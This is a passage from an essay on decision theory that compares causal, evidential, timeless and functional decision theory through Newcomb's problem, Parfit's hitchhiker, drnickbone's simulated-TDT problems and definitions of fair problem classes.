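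Each of these programs takes only the agent's actions as input, so none can respond to how AIXI chose or what it was about to choose. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) traces AIXI's escape from an impossibility theorem to this restriction, under which AIXI's expected reward, given its decision, cannot depend on how likely it thought that decision was.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call models of this kind dualistic. They think that dualism is accurate for a program that plays chess or go, and often wrong for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Their formulas show how much the boundary settles in advance. A dualistic model needs only a function that takes an action *a* and returns the probability of each outcome. Without the boundary, there may be a hidden state *s*, such as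 the contents of the opaque box, that is connected with both the action and the outcome *e*:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

When the agent considers doing *a*, CDT gives *s* the probability P(s), while EDT uses P(s | a). The choice between these probabilities doesn't arise in a dualistic model, so the model can't support either one. A critic who cites the standard models of ideal agents as evidence that the mind should count only through its acts is relying on an assumption that the models' designers made for other purposes.

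Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and affects the game only through the controller, and the game does not contain him. Emmy lives inside the environment that she is trying to improve. It is bigger than she is, so it can contain copies of her and people who study her. If it does, her actions are no longer the only way she affects it. AIXI is also like Alexei in that no environment it considers could contain a working copy of it, because those environments are all computable and AIXI is not.

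Ignoring the effects an agent's mind has on the world other than through its actions is harmless when nothing in the environment predicts or copies the agent. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor fills the boxes based on a forecast of the agent's choice, so ignoring those effects omits the central feature of the problem.

Removing the boundary makes it harder to prove that an agent learns, though. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They test it in about the simplest environment possible, which copies each of the agent's actions back to it. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct responses falls towards zero, while for ordinary AIXI it stays above a fixed positive number.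 This is a worst case in which an adversary chooses the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. Wyeth and Hutter also show that joint AIXI can learn any deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

An agent without the boundary doesn't have to follow TDT either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions together with everything else and evaluate their acts by EDT. Such an agent can treat its own choice as information about similar agents, such as other AI systems built on the same base model, and it cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. The work on embedded agents gives good grounds for rejecting the boundary as a general assumption, but leaves open which decision theory an agent without it should follow.

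### Acts and decision-types

Yudkowsky's reply to the objection starts by defining more exactly what an outcome may depend on. A problem's mechanism is the procedure that determines what each agent receives. In an action-determined problem, the only facts about the agent that the mechanism uses are the acts she has already performed. In a decision-determined problem, it uses only her decision-type, which is the choice she makes in the problem, given the agent she is. Resolutions she makes and then drops don't count.

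Newcomb's problem is decision-determined. Its mechanism uses the agent's decision-type twice, at seven in the morning when the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and at eight when she chooses. The predictor may make mistakes, as long as the odds are the same for all agents with the same decision-type. Nozick's original version narrowly fails to meet the definition, because a footnote says that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin, so the method matters as well as the choice. The gum problem is not decision-determined, because its mechanism refers to a gene, and neither is the green-sky problem, whose mechanism refers to a belief.

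An outcome can depend on more than a person's choice even if everyone who made the same choice has fared the same. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week. Vaccine B makes people of one genotype ill for a month and people of another ill for a day, but by coincidence only the first group has ever taken it. Everyone who has taken B was therefore ill for a month, yet anyone who knows that she belongs to the second group would be foolish to take A.

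In action-determined problems, no agent can do better than a causal agent with accurate beliefs and the same preferences. Both choose from the same acts, each act leads to the same probabilities of outcomes whoever performs it, and the causal agent picks the act whose outcomes are best on average.

For decision-determined problems, Yudkowsky constructs an agent called Gloria, who knows the table that gives the probabilities of outcomes for each decision-type. She calculates the expected utility of every row and makes the choice that corresponds to the best one. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right nine times in ten, taking one box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $101,000, so she takes one. No one can beat her on average, because any rival also has a decision-type that is a row in the same table.

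A causal agent can fall short here because she considers only one of the two places where her decision-type has an effect. Yudkowsky compares her to Randy, who may press a brown button for $1,000 or an orange one for $10,000. Pressing the orange button also cancels a deposit of $1,000,000 due on Wednesday. If Randy cannot consider the deposit when he decides, he presses orange and ends up with $10,000 instead of $1,001,000. His choice determines all three payments, but he considers only two of them. Likewise, a causal agent may know that her decision-type influenced the forecast, but she does not use that knowledge when she decides.

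Gloria's success follows almost directly from the way Yudkowsky defines her. He gives her complete knowledge of a table that real agents would have to work out, and she has no method for problems outside the class. TDT is meant to be the general theory that agrees with her within that class and with CDT on action-determined problems. Still, the construction helps answer the comparison to the green sky, because Newcomb's predictor doesn't reward a style of thinking. Someone who always picks the first option in alphabetical order gets exactly what a careful reasoner gets for the same choice. The critic can still say that the predictor rewards a bad choice, however people arrive at it.

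### Parfit's hitchhiker

The categorical objection also gains some of its force from the oddity of Newcomb's predictor, who has no apparent reason to hand out millions. Yudkowsky's main answer to this is Parfit's hitchhiker, in a version that gives the driver an ordinary motive. Taking the stranded traveller to the city costs the driver $20 in food and petrol. The traveller promises $100 on arrival. The driver cares only about money, so he gains $80 from someone who pays and loses $20 on someone who doesn't. If *h* is the probability that the traveller will pay, his expected profit is

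100h − 20

and he stops whenever *h* is above one fifth.

This driver cares only whether a traveller will pay him $100 in the city. He isn't rewarding irrationality, and he has no views on how people ought to think. Anyone who deals with other people will meet somebody who has an interest in guessing what she will do.

The guesses need not be good. Let r₁ be the chance of rescue for a traveller who would pay, r₀ the chance for one who wouldn't, and L the value in dollars that she puts on her life. The first can expect r₁ × (L − 100) and the second r₀ × L, so it is better to be someone who pays when

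(r₁ − r₀) × L > 100 × r₁

Suppose L is $1,000,000 and the driver, a poor judge of faces, picks up 50% of those who would pay and 49% of those who would not. Those who would pay still do better by an average of $9,950.

A causal theorist can explain much everyday honesty without giving up her theory. If future drivers will hear how the traveller behaved, paying has good effects, so a causal agent pays. Yudkowsky accepts this. A driver who relies only on reputation is reacting to past acts, so the problem remains action-determined. CDT gets into difficulty when the driver also responds to a blush or a catch in the voice that reveals what the traveller will do. Yudkowsky imagines the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades learning to read tiny facial movements.

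In real life, some people blush more than others, and some sincerely believe that they will pay and then don't. The outcome then depends on more than the traveller's decision-type, so Yudkowsky calls the real-life problem decision-contaminated and excludes it from Gloria's class of problems unless the driver is an ideal predictor. Even with an ideal predictor, the problem may not belong to that class. Yudkowsky's definition allows a mechanism to refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point, and a traveller left in the desert never gets to decide whether to pay in the city. So the argument that nobody can beat Gloria does not strictly cover the example that best answers the charge that such problems are artificial.

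The hitchhiker case refutes the factual claim and the idea that any influence of this kind must be arbitrary, but it has less force against the claim about rationality. A causal theorist can agree that people who would pay have better prospects in the desert, and still hold that a traveller who has reached the city has no reason to pay the $100.

### How small a dependence matters

Yudkowsky goes further and argues that CDT calculates expected utility wrongly if the way others treat us depends on our dispositions at all, even to a degree of 0.0001.

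In Newcomb's problem, let *d* be the difference that the agent's decision-type makes to the probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing gains *d* × $1,000,000 in expectation and costs $1,000, so it is worthwhile only if *d* is above 0.001. *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (Lewis 1981) uses the same figure for evidential agents. It is equivalent to the 50.05% threshold, since a predictor who is right with probability *R* gives *d* = 2*R* − 1. If *d* is 0.0001, one-boxing gains $100 in expectation and costs $1,000, so Gloria takes both boxes. CDT slightly misestimates what the options are worth but makes the same choice.

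Yudkowsky allows for this and replies that some choices, such as how much money to put into a project, are continuous, so a slightly different estimate produces a slightly different act. That is true, but ignoring a weak dependence usually loses very little. Suppose that the ordinary effects of choosing an amount *x* are worth −k(x − x₀)², which is highest at x₀, and that a weak dependence of strength ε adds εgx. The best choice is then x₀ + εg/2k. A causal agent who stays at x₀ loses ε²g²/4k, so if the dependence is ten times weaker, the loss is a hundred times smaller.

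The same dependence can be decisive when the stakes are higher. If the traveller values her life at $1,000,000, being someone who pays is worthwhile when r₁ − r₀ > 0.0001 × r₁. A difference of 0.0001 is enough whenever her rescue is less than certain. Everitt and colleagues point out more generally that a predictor need not be much better than random if enough is at stake. Their examples are employers who judge whether their staff are trustworthy and parents who guess what their children intend. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the form of the theory shouldn't depend on a threshold. Whether a causal agent does anything wrong, however, depends on how large the prize is relative to the payment.

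### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Two-boxers have long accepted that one-boxers leave with more money. In their original defence of CDT, Gibbard and Harper concluded that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrationality will be richly rewarded. Lewis responded similarly when one-boxers asked why two-boxers weren't rich if they were so smart. He answered that "the riches were reserved for the irrational", so the million was already absent when two-boxers chose, and they never had a choice about it.

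Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must accept the moral too, and whether a predictor could make people poor for being rational by the evidential standard. Suppose the predictor announces that it will leave a million for anyone it expects to make the choice that is irrational under EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is a sign of a million, so EDT recommends it. The same reasoning applies if the choice is two-boxing. If neither choice is irrational, the predictor never leaves a million, and EDT then favours two-boxing. Every case leads to a contradiction, so an evidential agent can't expect to be poor for choosing rationally. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, since two-boxers can consistently deny that the one-boxers' wealth proves anything, and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

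The philosopher James Joyce made the two-boxer's case with a version of Newcomb's problem that Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, credits to the philosopher Howard Sobel. A psychologist stops people on their way to the bank on a Monday and offers them a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 into the account of anyone he expected to refuse. Rachel takes the bill and Irene refuses it. Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the type to refuse. Rachel says she does, because she would then be rich. But she replies that this is a wish for the options Irene had, and that given her own options she was right to take the thousand.

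Yudkowsky replies that Rachel's wish is unusual. A gum-chewer with the gene may wish for different genes without wanting to decide differently, whereas Rachel wishes only that she were someone who refuses the money, for whatever reason. Joyce's comparison of types hides this real difference between the two problems. But the difference does not make Rachel inconsistent, because her wish is about what was true of her on Friday, and she acts on Monday. To get from that wish to refusing the money, she would need to accept that her decision on Monday settles what type she was on Friday, which causal theorists deny.

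Defenders of the objection can admit that a fully rational agent would have prepared for Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view on which an agent who never cultivated a disposition to take one box made a mistake earlier, but is still right to take both boxes once she faces the problem.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow asks what kind of wealth would be a sign of good choices. His two contestants, Erica and Chloe, imagine playing Newcomb's game many times against a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If someone always takes both boxes, the opaque box will be full in 10% of her games. If she always takes one, it will be full in 90% of them. The average winnings are:

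| | Box full in 10% of games | Box full in 90% of games |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $901,000 |

Erica, the one-boxer, compares her $900,000 with Chloe's $101,000. Chloe thinks the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. Chloe instead compares figures within a column, where two-boxing always adds $1,000. She judges an agent's rationality by the wealth the agent creates from what is available rather than the wealth the agent ends up with.

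Chloe's first attempt at a general rule fails in another game. A predictor who is right 80% of the time hides $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to choose. A player who takes the black door can expect $20 on average, but would have averaged $80 by taking the white door in the same games. The figures are reversed if she takes the white door. Under Chloe's rule both choices are irrational, so she has to revise it to judge strategies that mix the two. The two sides still disagree about the table, because a follower of TDT, like Erica, denies that she can hold the column fixed while she varies the row.

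Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper on FDT for a journal, extends the two-boxers' case in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He describes someone whose secret would ruin her if it came out. A blackmailer who is very good at predicting how people respond asks her for one dollar. The victim knows that nothing like this will happen to her again. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds that insane, since she is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits that this won't persuade anyone who sees the case differently.

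More generally, Schwarz thinks it is better to test a theory of choice by how well its followers do in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, than by how well they do on average over whole lives. By his test, selfish followers of CDT generally win, as they do when they pay the dollar. Selfish followers of FDT may do better over whole lives, because they meet fewer blackmailers, and an engineer designing an agent should care about that average. Schwarz would build his own agent to follow CDT and change what it wants. If it cares about its twin's prison sentence, it cooperates, and if it is proud enough, it refuses blackmail.

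Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT seems to do badly even on average. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so he has children and is miserable. This reasoning depends on asking what would follow if FDT in general gave a certain answer. Schwarz wonders why the man doesn't instead suppose that he is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, which is close to Yudkowsky's notion of a decision-type. On that supposition, the son's choice doesn't settle the father's unless the two run the same computation.

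Finally, Schwarz doubts that anyone has a neutral definition of a fair problem by which FDT always wins. The same doubt applies to Gloria. CDT is unbeatable when outcomes depend on acts, and Gloria is unbeatable when they depend on decision-types, so each does best on the problems made to fit it. Gloria's class is broader, since every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, and she ties with the causal agent on those. On the remaining problems, though, her lead depends on the comparison between columns that Chloe rejects.

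### A causal theorist who takes one box

Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing for decades before he came to see the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality as self-pitying. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), he argues that a causal decision theorist can take one box without changing her view of causes.

He begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks whether you have the intention, and if you do, you get the money whether or not you then drink. By noon the scan is over and drinking can only hurt you. Since you can foresee this, it seems you can't sincerely form the intention.

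Spohn's answer is to put the decision into the causal diagram as a separate item from the act. By a decision he means the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention. If you really decide before midnight, which includes deciding not to reopen the question, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking:

decision → reading → money

decision → drinking → illness

Deciding to drink brings $10,000 and an unpleasant afternoon, while deciding not to brings neither, so ordinary causal reasoning favours deciding to drink. Spohn models Newcomb's problem the same way, with the decision as a common cause of the act and the forecast, and concludes that a causal agent should decide to take only one box.

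This does not commit him to EDT. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he says, you should smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person would do better not to have the desire, and so not to smoke. The test is whether the decision causes the bad outcome or is only a sign of it.

Spohn acknowledges the weak point in his argument. In the usual story, you first hear about the boxes after the forecast, when you are standing in front of them. He has to say that you were committed to one box all along and that deliberation only reveals this. He compares the commitment to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you held before anyone asked. This is plausible for some people but strained for others. If the forecast is instead based on some earlier cause of the decision, the decision has no influence on it, and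 by Spohn's reasoning you should take both boxes.

### Dependence without influence

TDT doesn't need the decision to come before the forecast, because it relies on the decision to cause only the act, and it gives the mind no additional causal power. Yudkowsky imagines Randy calling out to Gloria that she would be $1,000 richer if she took both boxes. When she refuses, Randy concludes that she thinks her hand can move money into a closed box. Randy would have to believe that to take only one box himself, but Gloria doesn't. She could even be a short computer program that reads a table and returns the best row.

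When a predictor scans an agent's brain, the causation is ordinary, since the agent's earlier state causes both the forecast and her act. Two exact copies in separate rooms are a more revealing case, because they meet all the critic's requirements for an ideal mind's causal powers. Once they are apart, nothing that happens in one room affects the other, and each copy influences the world only through its act. TDT still tells each copy to cooperate, because one logical node determines both acts.

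*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) traces the disagreement to what the agent thinks she controls. She may think she controls a physical event, her own act here and now, or the output of an algorithm, and so what agents like her do in situations like this. The difference matters to a causal theorist, but an evidential theorist can ignore it because evidence about one is evidence about the other.

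The categorical objection therefore works against TDT only as a claim about rationality, that a non-causal dependence gives an agent no reason to act. Two-boxers can hold that position consistently, and the fact that one-boxers get rich doesn't refute it. Some critics of TDT also want to show that contradictions follow whenever an outcome depends on an ideal agent's mind other than through her acts.

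## Problems that punish the ideal choice

In the simplest argument to that effect, an agent has to press button A or button B. Let R be the ideal rule of choice, whatever it turns out to be. A machine pays the agent $100 if she presses the button that R does not recommend in this problem, and nothing if she presses the other.

Whether R recommends A or B, the other button pays, so an ideal rule should have recommended that one. The supposedly ideal rule R is therefore not ideal. A critic of TDT can conclude that the idea of an ideal choice makes sense only where outcomes depend on acts and not on the thinking behind them.

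This version is a reconstruction, but it closely resembles existing arguments. Lewis's argument about a predictor who pays people for irrational choices goes through the alternatives in the same way. In the discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT*, which drnickbone posted on the forum LessWrong in 2012, one participant describes a similar case, in which a predictor simulates the player and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated player did not choose. The participant calls this "a standard diagonal construction", after the method logicians use to build an object that differs from every item on a list.

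The trouble never arises when payoffs depend on the act alone. If an agent has a finite list of acts, each with a fixed payoff, at least one payoff is as high as any other. A rule can recommend that act, or the alphabetically first if several tie, and the payoffs stay as they were. In the two-button problem, the payoff u depends on the button *x* that the agent presses and also on R's recommendation *r*:

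u(x, r) = $100 if x and r differ, $0 if they are the same

| | R recommends A | R recommends B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent presses A | $0 | $100 |
| Agent presses B | $100 | $0 |

### Where the contradiction comes from

Anyone who could write R down as a program could build this machine, and nothing impossible would happen when people used it. Say that R recommends A. The machine then pays for B. Someone who follows R presses A and gets nothing, while someone who ignores R and presses B gets $100. (If R went round in circles and never produced a recommendation, the machine couldn't work, but that is a different difficulty.)

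The derivation goes wrong where it says that R should have recommended B. Pressing B pays when R recommends A, but it would have paid nothing if R had recommended B. An agent who always does what R recommends can only end up in the top left or bottom right cell of the table, and both contain $0, so changing R's recommendation would not have made her any richer.

To get a contradiction, the critic has to assume that an ideal rule always recommends an act that no other act would beat, given the recommendation. In symbols, u(r, r) must be at least as high as u(x, r) for every act *x*. No rule can meet that condition in the two-button problem, so no rule is ideal in that sense. Similarly, in the old puzzle about a village barber who shaves exactly the men who don't shave themselves, the answer is that there is no such barber, which doesn't make the idea of shaving incoherent.

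A less demanding condition is that u(r, r) be at least as high as u(s, s) for every alternative recommendation *s*. Both recommendations meet it here, since they tie at $0. The two conditions are equivalent when payoffs depend only on the act, because the recommendation then has no effect on an act's payoff, but they differ in Newcomb's problem. The less demanding condition is in effect the comparison that TDT makes, so a causal theorist will not accept it as an account of rational choice. But she can't insist on the stricter condition in every problem either, unless she accepts that some problems have no rational choice.

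The two-button problem does show that no rule is best in every problem that refers to the rule. If R recommends A, the rule "always press B" beats it, even though that rule would do badly almost anywhere else. Patching R with a special instruction for this machine would not help, because the patched rule is a new rule, and someone could build a new machine for it. Participants in the LessWrong discussion compare this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent list of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could generate leaves some true statement unproved. Adding that statement as an axiom gives a longer list, which leaves some other true statement unproved.

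The derivation doesn't carry over to Newcomb's problem, which does not refer to any particular rule. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined, so each decision-type has the same payoff for everyone, and one decision-type has the highest payoff. In the two-button problem, however, a follower of R gets $0 for either decision-type, while everyone else can get $100.

The two-button problem limits the argument for Gloria, the agent who looks up the best row in a table and acts on it. Yudkowsky assumes that her table is true, and she is unbeatable only if it stays true when she uses it. If a machine pays for whichever button Gloria's rule does not recommend, nobody can give her a true table of what each button pays, because she would press the button marked as paying and it would then not pay.

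### The simulated follower of TDT

The two-button machine is obviously rigged. In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, drnickbone looked for a less blatant problem, one in which the payoff depends only on which boxes an agent takes but TDT still loses.

A predictor that always tells the truth shows a visitor the usual two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. It explains that before she came in, it simulated an agent who follows TDT facing this same problem. If the simulated agent took only the opaque box, the predictor put $1,000,000 in that box. If the simulated agent took both, the predictor left it empty. It doesn't tell her which happened.

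A visitor who follows TDT treats her own choice and the simulated one as outputs of the same computation. If the output is "both", she gets $1,000, and if it is "one box", she gets $1,000,000, so she takes one box. A visitor who follows CDT takes both, as usual, and gets $1,001,000. A visitor who follows EDT does the same, because she can work out that the simulated agent took one box, and since it ran a different theory from hers, her choice is no evidence about what it did.

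The extra $1,000 is small, but drnickbone points out that the transparent box could hold almost as much as the opaque one. If it held $999,999, the TDT visitor would still leave with only $1 million, while the others would leave with nearly $2 million.

A cruder predictor might scan each visitor's brain and leave the opaque box empty for anyone who follows TDT. Everyone agrees that this would not count against the theory. But drnickbone's predictor doesn't need to examine the visitors. The boxes hold $1,001,000 for every visitor, and only those who follow TDT leave some of the money behind.

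The second problem has ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000. The visitor may take one box, and gets nothing if she tries to take more. Beforehand, the predictor simulated a TDT agent many times, found the box that the agent was least likely to take, and put the money there. If several boxes tied, it used the one with the lowest number.

Let p₁, p₂, …, p₁₀ be the probabilities with which a follower of TDT takes each box. The money is in the box with the smallest probability, so that probability is also her chance of winning. Ten numbers that add up to 1 can't all be larger than one tenth, so

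chance of winning = min(p₁, …, p₁₀) ≤ 1/10

The best she can do is choose at random with equal probabilities. All ten boxes then tie, so the money goes into box 1, and she wins it one time in ten. Anyone who follows another theory can go through the same reasoning, take box 1 and win every time. With a thousand boxes, the TDT visitor's chance falls to one in a thousand, while everyone else still wins.

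Randomising is sensible against an opponent who is trying to guess what you will do, which is why people choose the combination of a safe at random. In the two-box problem where a simulation of the player determines which box is empty, tossing a coin that the simulation cannot reproduce would win the $100 half the time. Randomising does not solve the ten-box problem, because the predictor responds to the player's probabilities and breaks ties in a way that outsiders can foresee.

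One participant suggested that the predictor should have to estimate the probabilities by running the simulation repeatedly and counting the choices. It could then never detect an exact tie. If a TDT agent really chose at random, the box with the lowest count would be a matter of luck, and outsiders would not know which one it was. drnickbone replied that the predictor could run the simulation a billion times and treat differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. The money would then nearly always go into box 1. The problem therefore doesn't require the predictor to read the agent's code, as long as it can observe enough of the agent's choices.

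### What the other visitors gain

The most common reply in the discussion was that anyone can make a theory do badly by naming it in the problem. The predictor could just as well simulate a follower of CDT. The simulated agent would take both boxes, so the opaque box would be empty and every visitor would leave with at most $1,000. No visitor would do better than one who follows CDT, but they would all miss out on the million dollars because the simulated agent followed CDT.

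The ten-box problem puts followers of the theory it names at a greater disadvantage. If the predictor simulates a follower of theory X, an agent who follows X wins at most one time in ten, while a follower of another theory wins every time if she has enough computing power to work out what X recommends. The same holds when X is CDT, although participants disagreed about what CDT recommends there. Some thought the simulated agent would randomise, and others thought it would never finish deliberating.

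A more interesting version of the problem treats TDT and CDT alike. The predictor tosses a coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads or a TDT agent on tails. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The TDT visitor takes only the opaque box, which is full half the time, and so averages $500,000. The CDT visitor takes both boxes and averages $501,000, so TDT again earns less.

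Another participant replied that the comparison between visitors is misleading, because they aren't competing with each other. Suppose that the coin decides which of any two theories the predictor simulates. A visitor who follows one of them can expect the following averages:

| | Other theory takes one box | Other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Her theory takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
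| Her theory takes both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the other theory recommends, a visitor wins $499,000 more on average if her own theory recommends taking one box. When TDT recommends one box, it adds $500,000 to every visitor's expected winnings, at a cost of $1,000 to its own followers. The CDT visitor wins more than the TDT visitor because she gets the same benefit without that cost. If TDT also recommended taking both boxes, followers of both theories would get $1,000.

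So a theory's followers can get as much as they possibly could and still end up with less than someone else. This is a good answer to the charge that TDT chooses badly in these problems. It is less helpful for defending TDT on the grounds that its followers end up richer than other people, since in these problems they don't.

Other participants argued that the visitors don't face the same problem. A CDT visitor who hears that the simulated agent follows TDT knows that she is not that agent, but a TDT visitor can't tell whether she is. Her uncertainty comes from the theory she follows, and no choice she makes could remove it. The predictor must also avoid lying to the simulated agent. If that agent hears that a simulation has already taken place, either the statement is false or there was an earlier simulation, and another before that, without end. To prevent this, drnickbone suggested that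 the predictor begin by telling everyone that they may be in a simulation. This works, but it makes the difference between the visitors clearer, because only the TDT visitor has to take the warning seriously.

A TDT agent might try to avoid the penalty by distinguishing itself from the simulation. Suppose two programs, Alice and Bob, are identical except for a comment giving the program's name. The predictor simulates Alice and shows her code to whichever program is choosing. Alice sees that the code is exactly her own and takes one box. Bob notices the different name, works out that Alice takes one box, and takes both. If Bob still counts as following TDT, the problem penalizes only one version of the theory. But the predictor doesn't have to show anyone the code, and every version has a matching problem that penalizes it. drnickbone also worried that programs which distinguish themselves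 this easily would stop cooperating with near-copies in the prisoner's dilemma.

One participant thought that a TDT agent who expected such problems would not want to switch to CDT, because the simulated agent would have the same reason to switch. It would then take both boxes, and the opaque box would be empty as a result. That is right if the simulation begins before the switch and includes it. But if the predictor always simulates an unmodified TDT agent, even when the real agent has switched, switching gains $1,000.

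### Principle or excuse?

Defenders of TDT and FDT respond to such examples by saying that a theory should be judged only on fair problems. Yudkowsky's reference entry *Fair problem class* (2017) defines a class of problems as fair if payoffs depend on agents' choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. Paying $10 to anyone who chooses X and nothing to anyone who chooses Y is fair. It would be unfair to pay the $10 only if the agent chose X because it comes first in the alphabet, since an agent who chose X because she wanted the money would get nothing.

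Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory can outperform all others in all settings. A mind reader could pay $1,000,000 only to followers of EDT, or only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and FDT would lose. They claim that FDT is superior in problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why someone takes one box. They argue that an agent may have no say in which decision procedure she runs, but that it is much harder to maintain that she has no say in what she does.

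As worded, these definitions make drnickbone's problems fair too. A visitor's payoff depends on which boxes she takes and on what the simulated agent did, not on her reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a very similar game in a footnote. Someone has a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl, who follows CDT, may win. Yudkowsky and Soares find the game intuitively unfair to Fiona and suggest comparing her result with Carl's in a game where he is the one copied. But they admit that they don't know a principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

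For the simulated-agent problem the conversion is easy, since only the name of the simulated theory has to change:

| Theory the predictor simulates | TDT visitor gets | CDT visitor gets |
|---|---|---|
| TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| CDT | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If each theory is judged on the version of the problem that names it, a TDT agent gets $1,000,000 and a CDT agent gets $1,000. In the ten-box problem, no agent can win more than one time in ten on the version that names its own theory. The footnote's suggestion gives sensible results where the conversion is obvious, but it can't defend the general claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem until someone explains how to do the conversion when it isn't obvious.

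One might also suspect that defenders of FDT chose their definition of a fair problem because their theory does well by it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks what it means for an outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem itself is unfair, since the payoff depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz finds a reading on which FDT's followers do better over the long run in many, though not all, fair problems, but he considers it peculiar and tailored to FDT.

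The word "fair" can't settle the dispute about Newcomb's problem. All sides can agree that a contest is worthless if it rewards people just for following a particular decision theory, and still disagree about whether a forecast of someone's act is part of her situation or a consequence of what she decides. Yudkowsky warned against relying on the word when he defended the hitchhiker example. People may call a hypothetical dilemma unfair, he wrote, but "what is the use of objecting that real life is unfair?" Likewise, if real predictors often simulated TDT agents and let other people collect the money, calling the arrangement unfair would do followers of TDT little good.

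One participant in the LessWrong discussion therefore thought it more useful to ask which problems agents will meet than to distinguish fair problems from unfair ones in theory. Drivers, lenders and employers have reason to predict what the people they deal with will do. It is harder to think of anyone who would gain by simulating a follower of one particular theory and then offering money to followers of another. This counts in favour of TDT, but it is an empirical claim, and someone who lived among more unusual predictors could reasonably reject it.

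Whether a problem is fair also has no bearing on what an agent should do once she is in it. Even if a predictor gives every CDT agent a billion dollars for turning up, a TDT agent in the same room should still try to leave with $1,000,000 rather than $1,000.

### Calling a function without reading its code

Programmers have a more exact way to draw the line. Write the agent as a function, agent(), and her whole situation as a program, world(), that returns her payoff. The program may call agent() wherever it likes and use the answer. It may not look at the code inside. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor then takes four lines:

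```
world():
    opaque = 1,000,000 if agent() is "one box", otherwise 0
    if agent() is "one box": return opaque
    otherwise: return opaque + 1,000
```

The first call to agent() is the forecast and the second is the act. Both calls have the same input (here, none), so they return the same answer. You can therefore find the best answer without knowing how the agent thinks. "One box" is better than "both", because the program returns $1,000,000 if you replace every call with "one box" and $1,000 if you replace every call with "both".

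The argument about finite lists also applies here. There are finitely many constants and each gives a fixed payoff, so one of them must be at least as good as the rest. Suppose someone aims the two-button machine at the agent herself, so that it pays for whichever button agent() does not return. The program then returns $0 for either constant. This is bad for her, but there is no contradiction, and no other choice would have served her better.

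To represent an imperfect predictor, the program only needs a random step that sometimes reverses the forecast.

If the agent receives information before she chooses, the function has inputs, and the constant becomes a policy that gives an answer for each input. With *m* possible answers and *k* possible inputs, there are mᵏ policies, which is still a finite number. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a perfectly accurate driver calls agent("in the city") while the traveller is still in the desert. If she values her life at $1,000,000, the policy of paying $100 is worth $999,900 and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. This avoids the problem Yudkowsky's definition had with the case, because a program can call a function on an input that never occurs.

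The gum case also fits, although Yudkowsky's class excludes it because it mentions a gene. The program draws the gene at random and calls the agent once, with a craving or no craving as her input. The best policy is to chew whether or not she has the craving.

This method doesn't work for a program that reads code. Suppose world() pays only if the text of agent() contains a belief that the sky is green, or an instruction to choose alphabetically. Replacing the call with a constant then removes the text that the payoff depends on. Two agents might return the same answer to every input and still be paid different amounts. The ban on reading code therefore excludes the green-sky case and the predictor who scans visitors for TDT, without mentioning any decision theory.

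The program that simulates a follower of TDT calls tdt() where Newcomb's problem first calls agent(). For a CDT agent, tdt() is part of the environment and returns "one box". She has only her own call to replace with a constant, and "both" is the better constant by $1,000. For a TDT agent, tdt() and agent() are the same function under two names. If she replaced only the call to agent(), she would conclude that "both" pays $1,001,000, but she would get $1,000 by returning it. She has to replace the two calls together, which makes "one box" the better constant.

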